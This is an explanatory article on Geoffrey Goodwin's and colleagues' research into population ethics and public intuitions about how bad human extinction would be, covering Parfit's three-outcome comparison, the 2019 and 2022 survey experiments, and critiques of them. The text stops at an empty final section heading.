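# Geoffrey Goodwin's population-ethics research and the psychology of human extinction

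## Why the value of future people bears on how bad extinction would be

Population ethics is the study of how to judge outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gave the field its present shape, and for decades almost no one but philosophers studied it. Geoffrey Goodwin, a moral psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, is one of a small group of researchers who have since put its questions to the public. They have asked whether one more happy person makes the world better, how to weigh the size of a population against its happiness, and how bad human extinction would be.

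People's typical answers about extinction and future people seem to be in tension. When Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked Americans about human extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, most called it bad and felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it. But most did not rank it as far worse than near-extinction, a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves survivors from whom humanity could recover. This is surprising because Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Population ethical intuitions* that people on average think a world improves when it gains one more happy person, and extinction would rule out every happy person who might otherwise have existed. These answers come from different samples, and nobody need hold all of them at once, but they are what the average respondent says, and it isn't obvious whether they conflict.

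### Four views about adding people

The relevant views here are axiological judgments, which concern how good or bad an outcome is, not whether an act that brings it about is right. Caviola and colleagues point out that these two kinds of judgment can differ. Most people would probably agree that five people suffering is a worse outcome than one person suffering, but many of them would still say it is wrong to push someone off a footbridge to spare the five.

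Totalists judge how good a population is by its total happiness minus suffering, while averagists judge it by its average happiness. On a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad and +100 is the best life imaginable, ten people at +80 have a total of 800, and a hundred people at +70 have a total of 7,000. A totalist therefore prefers the hundred people, while an averagist prefers the ten because their average is higher.

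Each view has a consequence that most philosophers find hard to accept. Totalism implies that a billion people at +100 would be less good than a population of over 100 billion at +1, with lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Averagism implies that adding an extremely unhappy person can be an improvement. Caviola and colleagues give the case of ten extremely unhappy people joined by an eleventh who is also extremely unhappy, but slightly less so than the rest, which raises the average.

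The intuition of neutrality is the view that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse. On this view, if a couple could have a happy child without affecting anyone else, having the child would not make the world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed this view in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

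Few people want to say the same about misery. The asymmetry is the view that adding a person with a miserable life is bad but adding a person with a happy life is only neutral. Parfit's example is a couple who might have a Wretched Child or a Happy Child. On the asymmetry it would be wrong to have the Wretched Child, while the couple have no moral reason to have the Happy one. (Parfit states it in terms of right and wrong; the axiological version concerns only whether the world gets better or worse.)

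The asymmetry is hard to justify. One common argument starts from the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If existing also cannot be better or worse for a person than never existing, then the Happy Child's existence is better for nobody, and is therefore neutral. But the same reasoning makes the Wretched Child's existence neutral too, which is the result people wanted to avoid.

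Parfit offered a repair, which assumes that causing people to exist can be good or bad for them and holds that it is wrong, other things being equal, to do what is bad for anyone who ever lives. Having the Wretched Child is bad for that child, while not having the Happy Child is bad for no one because that child never exists. Parfit thought this was the best explanation of the asymmetry but rejected it because of a case he called Depletion, in which a community adopts a policy that later causes a great decline in the quality of life. The people who live through the decline would never have existed under a different policy, and they don't regret existing, so none of them can complain that the policy made them worse off. Parfit judged that the policy is still open to moral objection. If he was right, an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person, which removes the main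 support for ignoring people who never come to exist.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of the same book, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and extinction. He predicted that most people would choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

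His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Parfit wrote that if this possible history were compressed into a day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion comes to about 0.4 seconds.) A war that killed everyone would end this history almost at the start, rather than interrupting it as a war with survivors would.

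Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the vast reduction in the possible sum of happiness. Parfit cited the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that the destruction of mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness but cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Its members would mourn the achievements that future centuries would have brought. A survey respondent who gives Parfit's answer may therefore care very little about how many happy people there will be.

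The prediction about most people went untested for 35 years, although Schubert remarked in a blog post on the 2019 experiments that philosophers often cited it. For their test, Schubert and colleagues replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations of its own. They also left the cause of the catastrophe open and lowered the toll from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. The later sections use their terms. The first difference is the gap in badness between no catastrophe and near-extinction, and the second difference is the gap between near-extinction and extinction. A person finds extinction uniquely bad if they judge the second difference to be greater than the first.

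### The arithmetic for eight billion people

Suppose eight billion people are alive and a catastrophe kills 80% of them. The first difference is then 6.4 billion deaths. Extinction would also kill the remaining 1.6 billion, so the second difference in deaths is a quarter as large. With Parfit's original 99%, the two differences are 7.92 billion and 80 million deaths. The change to 80% therefore made it somewhat easier, if anything, for participants to find extinction uniquely bad.

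But the second difference also includes every life that would have followed. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a conservative estimate of how many lives that could be. He took Parfit's billion years and assumed that the Earth could sustain a billion people throughout, which gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Including settlement of other planets and minds that run on computers raises his estimates by many orders of magnitude. The 10¹⁶ figure is an estimate of what is possible, not a forecast, but its population assumption isn't optimistic, since a billion is fewer than the 1.6 billion people who would survive the 80% catastrophe.

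If a life that never happens counts as much as a death, the second difference is about 1.6 million times as large as the first. Matthew Rendall, who has written on the badness of extinction, quotes an estimate of "something like a million times worse" for Parfit's version, which is the same order of magnitude.

The huge number is more than the argument needs. The second difference overtakes the first once the lost future holds more than 4.8 billion lives (6.4 billion minus 1.6 billion), and that is fewer people than are alive today. Or keep the 10¹⁶ and shrink the value of each future life instead. Let *w* be the weight of one future happy life relative to one death. Extinction is uniquely bad whenever

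1.6 billion + *w* × 10¹⁶ > 6.4 billion,

which holds for any *w* above roughly one two-millionth. Someone who thinks a future person matters a hundred thousand times less than a person killed today still lands on Parfit's side. What decides the matter is whether future lives count at all, and here the four views divide.

| View | How a future happy life counts | The second difference |
|---|---|---|
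| Totalism | In full | 1.6 billion deaths plus up to 10¹⁶ lives |
| Averagism | Only through its effect on the average | Depends on how happy future people would be |
| Intuition of neutrality | Not at all | 1.6 billion deaths |
| The asymmetry | Not at all, while a miserable life counts against the future | 1.6 billion deaths, minus the misery that extinction would prevent |

Bostrom's argument openly relies on assumptions close to totalism. He assumes that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. He adds that future lives could be considerably better than the average life now, with less disease, poverty and injustice. A totalist needs some such belief to conclude that extinction would be bad, because if future lives held more suffering than happiness, adding up their value would make extinction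 the better outcome by an equally large margin.

For an averagist, how bad extinction would be depends almost entirely on how good future lives would be, and very little on how many there would be. Suppose everyone up to now has averaged +50 and future people would average +70. Humanity's survival would then raise the average across all of history to nearly +70, whether there were 10¹⁴ future people or 10¹⁶. If future people would only match the average so far, then on this view it would not be worse if they never lived.

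Under the asymmetry, happy future lives do not offset miserable ones. Even if only one life in a million were miserable, 10¹⁶ future lives would include ten billion miserable ones. Some philosophers have argued that anyone who accepts the asymmetry should therefore favour extinction. Others dispute this inference, as Caviola and colleagues note.

So the public's answers are inconsistent only if people think that adding happy people improves the world, expect a long and decent future, and have that future in mind when answering. A person who meets all three conditions should find extinction uniquely bad. If any condition is missing, a person can consistently judge the first difference to be larger. Believing that extinction must be prevented doesn't make these answers inconsistent, because eight billion deaths are reason enough to prevent it.

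### Goodwin and the authorship of the studies

Goodwin has an undergraduate degree in psychology from the University of Queensland and a doctorate from Princeton. Goodwin is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, which lists social cognition, moral psychology and reasoning as research areas. Much of Goodwin's earlier work is about how people judge moral character and whether they regard moral claims as objective. In a 2020 paper, Goodwin and Hanne Watkins reported that people feel more obligation towards future generations after reflecting on the sacrifices of past ones.

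The closest forerunner of the population-ethics research is *Valuing different human lives* (2014), which Goodwin wrote with Justin Landy, then his doctoral student. They asked whether people value all lives equally regardless of age, and found that people treat lives more equally when judging the right not to be killed than when judging the right to be saved. In one dilemma, described in the university's magazine Omnia, an emergency-room doctor has a single dose of an antiviral drug and three dying patients: a 35-year-old, a 10-year-old and an infant. Most people choose to save the 10-year-old.

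Landy pointed out that bioethicists had expected people to save whoever had the most years left to live, which would have been the infant. In the follow-up studies, participants favoured older children because others had invested more in them, because they understood death better, and above all because they had richer relationships. People acquire these things by living for a while, and someone who doesn't yet exist has none of them. An emergency-room choice is very different from a judgment about human extinction, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people value lives by adding up the happy years ahead, which is the reasoning that makes the 10¹⁶ figure important. Caviola and colleagues cite the paper as a rare earlier study of axiological judgments in moral psychology.

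Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola, as joint first authors, and Nadira Faber wrote the 2019 paper that tested Parfit's prediction. Goodwin did not work on it. The three authors suggested that if extinction is uniquely bad, governments should arguably invest much more in preventing it.

Caviola, David Althaus, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen and Goodwin wrote the 2022 paper on hypothetical populations. According to its credit statement, Caviola conceived the project and wrote the first draft, and Caviola and Althaus collected and analysed the data. All four planned the studies, interpreted the results and helped write the manuscript. Effective Altruism Funds, a grant-maker, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Althaus worked, funded the research.

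Goodwin is also the last-named author of the later survey research. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (2024), joint first authors Matthew Coleman and Caviola, with Joshua Lewis of New York University and Goodwin, asked people in the United States and China how likely they think extinction is and how much priority preventing it deserves. The same four people presented a conference poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, on whether people want humanity to last for reasons beyond the welfare of those who will live. Caviola, a psychologist now at the University of Cambridge, is the only person who worked on all of these projects.

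## Experiments on the value of hypothetical populations

Caviola and colleagues studied how people weigh happiness, suffering and population size by describing imaginary worlds to Americans online and asking how good those worlds would be. They ran nine experiments and preregistered all but Studies 2a and 2b (on adding one person), recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The paper's abstract gives a total of 5,776 participants, but the samples add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions. The extra thousand is probably a typing error, because an earlier preprint by Caviola and colleagues gave 4,374, which is 4,776 minus the 402 people in Study 2b.

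### How many happy people outweigh an unhappy one

In Study 1a, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some of them constantly felt something "similar to the feeling of falling in love", and the rest felt something similar to torture. Participants said what percentage of people would have to be happy for the world to be "overall positive", meaning that it would be better for it to exist than not. The average answer was 76%. A second group imagined that everyone alternated between the two states, and their average answer was that people would have to be happy 75% of the time.

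That ratio doesn't prove that people give suffering extra weight, because torture may be more intense than falling in love. Study 1c tried to rule out this explanation by using mild feelings. Participants were told that the good and bad feelings were equally intense, and that a person who had an hour of each would call the two hours neutral overall. The average answer fell to 62% for a population and 60% for a single life. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%. So a large minority weighed happiness and suffering equally, while the others wanted a wider margin.

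Study 1b gives a reason not to read any of these percentages as an exchange rate. It used the −100 to +100 scale and varied whether people's happiness and unhappiness were mild or extreme. Suppose mild means one point and extreme means 100. If the happy people are at +1 and the unhappy people at −100, total happiness is positive only when more than 99% of people are happy. If they are at +100 and −1, about 1% is enough. Participants' average answers were 82% and 62%, respectively. These differ in the right direction, but by 20 percentage points rather than 98. The 82% is also too low for total happiness to be positive. In a world of 1,000 people, the happy people would contribute 820 points and the unhappy people would subtract 18,000. Participants seem to have picked a share of happy people that sounded acceptable and then adjusted it somewhat for intensity.

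The question itself may also be a problem. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the paper. One of them, Stijn Bruers, who works on welfare economics and ethics, wrote in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) that the paper had overlooked one explanation for its seemingly contradictory results, which David Reinstein quotes in his summary of the evaluations. Participants in Studies 1a to 1c were all asked when a world becomes overall positive. If they had been asked when a world becomes overall negative, they might have wanted a clear majority of unhappy people too. Someone who needs 62% happy people before calling a world good, and 62% unhappy people before calling it bad, weighs the two equally and is just reluctant to judge the worlds in between. The paper has no reversed version of the question, so this explanation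 remains possible.

### Adding one person

Study 2a began with a world of one million people, all at 0 on the scale. A new person could join them, either at +100 with a life "full of bliss and joy" or at −100 with a life of suffering and misery. Participants rated how much better or worse this would make the world, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). In Study 2b, separate groups saw the happy and unhappy versions, and the starting world was either empty or full, with ten billion neutral people. Participants in both studies were also asked about adding a neutral person.

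| World before the addition | Happy person added | Neutral person added | Unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people (2a) | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| Empty (2b) | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion neutral people (2b) | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

Anyone who holds the intuition of neutrality should answer 4 for the happy person. Anyone who holds the asymmetry should do the same, but give the unhappy person a lower score. The average for the happy person was above 4 in all three worlds. It was also about as far above 4 as the average for the unhappy person was below it, which surprised Caviola and colleagues, who had expected misery to count for more. The empty world helps to rule out the explanation that participants were thinking of the good a happy person does for others, because nobody else lives there.

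These ratings can't separate totalism from averagism, since adding a person at +100 to a neutral world raises both its total and its average. Comparing the empty and full worlds is more informative. A totalist values the addition equally in both, while an averagist values it far more in the empty world, where it sets the average at +100, than in the full one, where it raises the average of ten billion people by a hundred-millionth of a point. Participants' ratings fell in between, at 1.64 points above the midpoint for the empty world and 0.74 for the full one.

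The Unjournal's anonymous second evaluator objected to describing such ratings as what "people believe", because an average of differing moral positions may be nobody's position. An average of 4.74 could mean that most participants mildly approved of the extra person, or that a majority chose 4 and a minority were enthusiastic. So the studies are evidence against the claim that almost everyone finds neutrality intuitive, but the averages don't show how many people do.

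The economist Dean Spears had tried to measure that share in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019). Participants read about a couple who had two children and were unsure about having a third. They classified possible facts about the child as an ethical reason in favour, an ethical reason against, or irrelevant. In each of two samples, nearly three-quarters said that an especially happy life would count in favour and an especially unhappy one against. The asymmetric answer, that only the unhappy life matters, was given by 12.5% and 15.1%.

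Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that these numbers overstate the support for creating happy people. A happy child would also bring joy to its parents and siblings, and the couple may have been worrying about illness or an unhappy child, in which case the good news only removes a reason against having the child. Aaron also points to Spears's later studies, which described the child's quality of life on a scale from 0 to 10. Even for the best possible life, no more than about 47% of participants said that it counted in favour of having the child.

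Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, accepts that the true share is "almost certainly not a number in my paper". But Spears thinks it would be a problem for the asymmetry if a quarter, a half or even three-quarters of people found it intuitive, because its defenders rely so heavily on its being intuitive. Spears also doubts that the intuition comes before theory if isolating it takes this much philosophical care. The gap between 75% and 47% is a good reason not to quote either number as the public's view. Spears's more modest claim, that many people don't share the intuition, survives Aaron's criticisms and fits Studies 2a and 2b.

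### Size against average happiness

The last four experiments compared whole populations. In Study 3a, participants read about two civilizations that would each last for millions of years, one with ten times as many people as the other. The people in both were equally happy or equally unhappy. Participants then answered the question "If only one civilization could come into existence, which would you prefer?" Everyone went on to answer the same questions about civilizations of neutral people. In the table, scores above 4 mean a preference for the larger civilization, and scores below 4 mean a preference for the smaller one.

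| People alive at any one time | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

A strict averagist would answer 4 throughout, because the two civilizations always have the same average. Participants preferred more happy people, but this preference weakened as the populations grew, and it reversed at one billion against ten billion. Worries about crowding may partly explain this. Caviola and colleagues told participants to assume that there were several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation or resource shortages, and excluded people who didn't accept this. Several participants still mentioned crowding in their comments.

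The reversal matters less for the extinction argument than it might seem. Both civilizations in Study 3a last equally long, so the question is about how many people live at once, whereas most of Parfit's future people come from how long humanity might last.

When asked for an ideal population size, the median participant gave 1.5 million for the happy civilization and 100 for the unhappy one. Oddly, the second answer wasn't zero. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some people may want humanity to continue for its own sake, even in misery.

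Study 3b held the total constant and varied the average. One civilization had 4,000 people at +60 and the other had 6,000 people at +40. The totals are equal:

4,000 × 60 = 240,000 and 6,000 × 40 = 240,000

A totalist should therefore be indifferent and answer 4. The average answer was 2.35, a clear preference for the smaller and happier civilization, and it barely changed when the populations were in the millions or billions. But only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal. When asked to calculate the total for the happy civilizations, just 35% got it right, and about as many repeated the +60 or +40. The second evaluator thought this suggested that some answers might be "merely random behavior" from people forced into an unfamiliar framework. But random answers would average close to the midpoint, and these didn't. The preference also held among participants who did the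 arithmetic correctly.

Study 3c set average happiness against total happiness. One civilization always had 1,000 people at +100, for a total of 100,000. Participants preferred a civilization of 100,000 people when its members were at +90, were roughly indifferent when they were at +70, and preferred the smaller civilization when they were at +50. Raising the number of people at +50 to a billion hardly made the larger civilization more appealing, although its total happiness was then 500,000 times that of the smaller one. Caviola and colleagues infer that people have a minimum acceptable average, somewhere above +50, and that no increase in numbers can make up for falling below it.

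That threshold depends on people reading the scale as intended, and many didn't. Caviola and colleagues excluded 159 of the 622 recruits because they couldn't say how a person at 0 would feel. Of these, 96 thought that 0 meant extremely unhappy, which would make +50 look like a mediocre life. The pattern was the same with and without the excluded participants. But the researchers concede that it is unclear how even the remaining participants understood the scale, or whether people agree that a neutral point exists.

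In Study 3d, participants tended to prefer a civilization with more total suffering but a better average. Civilization A had 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable. Civilization B had the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90, which made its total almost twice as bad (−190,000 against −100,000) but raised its average to −95. The preference for B was even stronger when the additional people were at −10.

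Yet the same participants leaned towards "bad", with an average answer of 3.31 out of 7, when asked in general whether it is good or bad for new unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the current average. In the groups that judged unhappy populations, 35% contradicted themselves, rejecting such additions in the abstract and favouring them in the concrete cases. People who see two populations side by side may judge each as a whole, as they would a single life. A life with some hours at −90 sounds slightly better than one spent entirely at −100. The general question may direct attention to the extra people, making it obvious that their suffering is bad.

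### Judging outcomes and judging acts

All nine experiments asked about outcomes, and people seem to be much stricter about acts. The average participant in Study 1a counted a world as worth having even if a quarter of its people felt something like torture. In a pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman (2001), participants considered a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and other people similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it. When asked how many people would have to receive the pleasure before they would press it, all but one said that no number was large enough.

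Caviola and colleagues found a similar gap in preliminary work. They asked 172 people to imagine a button that would create a new world containing ten people who generally suffer, and to say how many generally happy people the world would also need before they would press it. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each person who suffers. They warn that differences in wording could account for part of the gap.

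This distinction allows for a version of the asymmetry. People may think that creating a miserable person is wrong and that creating a happy one is good but not required, even if they rate the two outcomes as equally far from neutral. Studies 2a and 2b can't rule this out, since they didn't include questions about what anyone ought to do. The axiological ratings are still the relevant ones for judging whether extinction is uniquely bad, since that is a question about outcomes.

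### Rival readings of the results

Caviola and colleagues suggest that many people, "especially after more careful reflection", may support a broadly totalist position, which would give future generations far more weight than they get now. Their evidence comes from Studies 3c and 3d, in which they told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Reflection did move answers towards totalism. For happy populations in Study 3d, the average rose from 3.33 to 3.91, where 1 is the averagist answer and 7 the totalist one, but this still left reflective participants near the midpoint. For unhappy populations, the average rose only from 2.73 to 3.03, which was not statistically significant, and reflective participants still favoured adding the sufferers at −90. Caviola and colleagues also admit that their findings don't show that reflection always favours totalism.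 Study 3c displayed the average, but participants had to multiply to get the total, so thinking harder may just have helped them notice the total.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws nearly the opposite lesson. The Center, which campaigns on suffering, relies mainly on Study 3a. As populations grew, participants cared less about having more happy people and more about having fewer unhappy ones. If that trend continues to the enormous populations that space settlement might allow, the Center argues, people would think it much more important to prevent a vast miserable future than to create a vast happy one. Governments that truly represented those people would then share the priority, though the Center does not claim that popular support would make it right. It also cites the 100-to-1 ratio. (David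 Althaus, one of the paper's authors, commented on the post, and Althaus's employer at the time was one of the paper's two funders.)

The ratings for neutral civilizations weaken this argument. They also fell as the populations grew, so part of the trend is a general dislike of very large populations. Subtracting the neutral ratings roughly isolates the effects of happiness and misery. Happiness adds 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23 points as the populations get larger, and misery takes away 1.61, 1.42 and 1.16, so the effect of misery shrinks with size instead of growing. It is still at least three times the effect of happiness in every comparison, which supports the Center's broader claim that people care more about avoiding misery on a large scale. However, participants may have imagined the misery as more intense than the happiness. The 100-to-1 ratio concerns an act, and Study 3d suggests the opposite,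 since people there chose the larger miserable population.

Bruers has only "weak confidence" that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, and expects their answers to depend on which options are available. For example, people might hold the asymmetry more strongly when it lets them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Bruers proposes testing whether someone who prefers population A to population B still does so once a third population becomes possible. The paper's results already show something like this dependence, since people call an extra sufferer bad in Study 2b but favour a thousand of them in Study 3d. However, participants in 2b judged whether a world had got better or worse, while those in 3d judged which of two civilizations it would be better to bring into existence. The paper lists these differences in wording among its limitations, and until someone puts the same question to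 people with different sets of options, it will be hard to tell whether the wording or the options led to the different answers.

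## Experiments comparing extinction with near-extinction

Nobody dies in the 2022 experiments. Participants compared worlds that might come into existence, whereas a catastrophe that ended humanity would kill everyone alive as well as preventing all later lives. Three years earlier, Schubert and colleagues had studied how people weigh these two losses against each other. (They give a total of 2,507 participants, although their samples of the public and of students add up to 2,485.)

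They began by asking whether extinction is bad at all. In Study 1, 143 of 183 Americans (78%) said that it is. Participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it (an average of 6.01 out of 7) and tended to think they had a moral obligation to do so (5.69). They also rated funding prevention as more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care (5.43, where 4 is the midpoint).

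Later surveys also found that most people think extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 69% and 66% of participants in two American samples, and 70% in a Chinese sample, said extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. These shares are lower than the earlier 78%, but participants could also answer that extinction would be neither good nor bad, and between 21% and 27% did. Fewer than one in ten said it would be good.

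Study 1 also included a population-ethics question about whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45, which is lower than the 2022 averages for adding a happy person, but the two scales differ. A 4 on the 2022 scale meant that the world would be equally good either way. The 2019 scale ran from "definitely not better" to "definitely better", so anyone who holds the intuition of neutrality should have answered 1. The 4.45 average could reflect hesitant agreement or a mixture of firm yeses and firm noes.

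People who gave higher answers to this question were only slightly more likely to find extinction bad (a correlation of 0.22, or about 5% of the variation). Participants' expectations about the future predicted their views much better. The better they thought the future would be, the worse they considered extinction (a correlation of 0.51, or 26% of the variation). Hope for the future may make extinction seem bad, but disliking humanity could also lead someone both to expect a worse future and to mind extinction less.

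### The three-outcome task

Studies 2a to 2c tested Parfit's prediction in two steps. Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Participants who ranked the outcomes differently were not asked this question, because it would make little sense to them.

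The task depends on people believing that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe, which is why it kills 80% of people rather than Parfit's 99%. If the survivors died out or never rebuilt civilization, humanity would lose its long future after near-extinction too, and the first difference would include almost everything that extinction destroys. However, the basic version of the task, used as the control, did not mention recovery.

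In Study 2a, 1,251 British participants each saw one of five versions. One replaced the human victims with zebras. In another, the catastrophe killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could still have a long future if some people survived but none if everyone died. In the utopia version, humanity survived to enjoy a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", after a period of recovery if 80% had died.

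Study 2b repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. Studies 2c and 3 used only the control and utopia versions. Study 2c had 196 participants, all Oxford students, and Study 3 had 71, who all named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Existential risks are threats of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

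| Version | British | American | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people would not find extinction uniquely bad. In the British control group, only 50 of the 213 people who answered the second question did. They made up 19% of the full group of 257. In the American control group, the share of the full group was 16% (27 of 164). Nobody knows how the people who gave other rankings would have answered the second question, but even if all 44 of the British ones had found extinction uniquely bad, the British share would have been only 37%.

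Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about these experiments, advised against reading much into the unexpected rankings, because online platforms always produce some answers that are hard to understand. This explanation is less convincing for the Oxford students. In their control group, 34 of 99 gave an unexpected ranking, compared with 15 of 97 in the utopia group. Participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, but leaving these people out means that the groups in the table are no longer strictly comparable. When everyone is counted, the shares are 24% and 65%, and the gap is still about 40 percentage points.

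### Concern for the victims

Schubert and colleagues suggest two explanations for the control result. People may feel strongly for the victims and therefore focus on immediate death and suffering, most of which would already occur in near-extinction. They may also neglect the long-term consequences.

The zebra and sterilization versions test the first explanation. People probably feel less for an individual zebra than for an individual human, but may still care about the species. Schubert and colleagues chose zebras because losing them would have little effect on humans, unlike losing pigs or dogs. The share who found extinction uniquely bad nearly doubled in both countries, as the explanation predicts.

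Replacing humans with zebras changes people's sympathy for the victims, but it also removes the danger to themselves and everyone they love. If a catastrophe killed 80% of humanity, each of them would have an 80% chance of dying, so most of the personal danger falls within the first difference. People may also find it easier to believe that zebras would recover, since humans would be there to protect the survivors.

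In the sterilization version, humans are still the victims but are not killed. The share doubled in Britain, but in the United States it rose only from 19% to 29%, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). Across both countries, the share was 39%, compared with 22% for the control, so there is probably an effect, although its size is uncertain. Part of the effect may come from harm to people already alive rather than the loss of future generations. If everyone became sterile, the last people would grow old with no younger people to care for them or keep society running, which would add to the second difference.

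Even so, 53% of British and 71% of American participants in the sterilization version judged the first difference to be greater. Concern about people being killed can't explain these answers, because nobody was killed. Some participants may have been thinking of the grief of couples who wanted children. Others may have noticed that 0% to 80% is a bigger step than 80% to 100%. All five versions used the same percentages, so the experiments can't show how many people answered for this reason. Varying the size of the smaller catastrophe would help to find out.

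### Neglect of the long term

The reminder tests the second explanation. With it, the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled in both countries, to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States. A few sentences about the long-term future should not have changed so many answers if people had already thought about it and decided that it mattered little.

The reminder may also have steered participants, though. It used bold type to draw attention to the consideration that favours Parfit's answer, and some people may have taken this as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. No version drew similar attention to the victims. When an audience member at the 2018 talk asked about a version that emphasised suffering, Schubert replied that the team had not considered one. Without such a version, it is unclear whether people especially neglect the long term or whether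 their answers just follow whatever the text emphasises.

Schubert also said that the reminder added no new information and only highlighted inferences that participants could have made themselves. That is true only of participants who already assumed that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people. The statement that recovery remained possible was new to anyone who doubted it, and it moved the loss of the future from the first difference to the second. In the same talk, Schubert named doubts about recovery as one possible reason people care little about the lost future.

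Survey evidence somewhat supports the idea that people care about long-term losses once someone mentions them. When Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad, the three they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Two of the three concern more than the immediate victims. However, rating a reason on a list is much easier than thinking of it unprompted.

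### What the utopia version adds

The utopia version had by far the largest effect. In both countries, its share was about 27 percentage points higher than the reminder's. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people's judgments depend on how good they think the future will be, as well as on whether they think about it.

The utopia version differed from the reminder in more than the quality of the future, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality. The reminder described a long future and a recovery as possible, while the utopia version presented both as certain. The utopia version also stated that extinction would mean the permanent loss of "all of human knowledge and culture", which the reminder did not mention. Any of these changes could have contributed to the extra 27 points. A version with a long, secure future that was no better than the present would have separated the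 effect of quality from the others. Schubert called the utopia text "a very strong manipulation" and accepted that a weaker one might have persuaded fewer people.

The majority who found extinction uniquely bad in this version were not necessarily totalists. An averagist should agree with them, since future people would be much happier than people today, and so should someone who cares mainly about knowledge and culture. A fairly large minority, 23% of British and 33% of American participants, still judged the first difference to be greater, even though extinction would prevent a long and wonderful future. That is the right answer if future happy lives count for nothing, as the intuition of neutrality and the asymmetry both imply. But some of these participants may not have believed in the utopia.

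(The counts are more reliable here than the published test statistic. Schubert and colleagues give a chi-square of 30.30 for the British utopia version against the control, but 165 of 215 people against 50 of 213 gives about 119. The counts for the reminder do give 30.30, so the figure was probably printed beside the wrong comparison. The correct value makes the evidence for a difference much stronger.)

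### Reflection, and people who had already thought about it

Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind. Higher scorers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Each extra point raised the odds by about 16% in the British sample and 23% in the American one. (These figures come from the regression coefficients. The published British odds ratio of 1.6 doesn't fit its coefficient and is probably a misprint for 1.16.)

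Schubert and colleagues took this as a sign that more people might agree with Parfit if they reflected more carefully. But people who do well on the test may differ from others in ways that affect their answers without any extra reflection on extinction. For example, they may be better with numbers or more used to strange hypothetical questions. To find out whether reflection changes minds, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to reflect and others to answer quickly. Caviola and colleagues did this in two of the 2022 experiments, but for choices between hypothetical civilizations, not for the three outcomes.

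The participants in Study 3 had probably thought a great deal about extinction. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through social media groups about existential risk and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the control version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues argue that this supports the validity of the task, because it links people's answers to their real-world behavior. They add that seeing extinction as uniquely bad may be a key motivator for people who devote themselves to preventing it. But joining these groups could also have led participants to this view, since Parfit's argument is well known there and many may have learned the answer after they joined.

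### How settled the public's answers are

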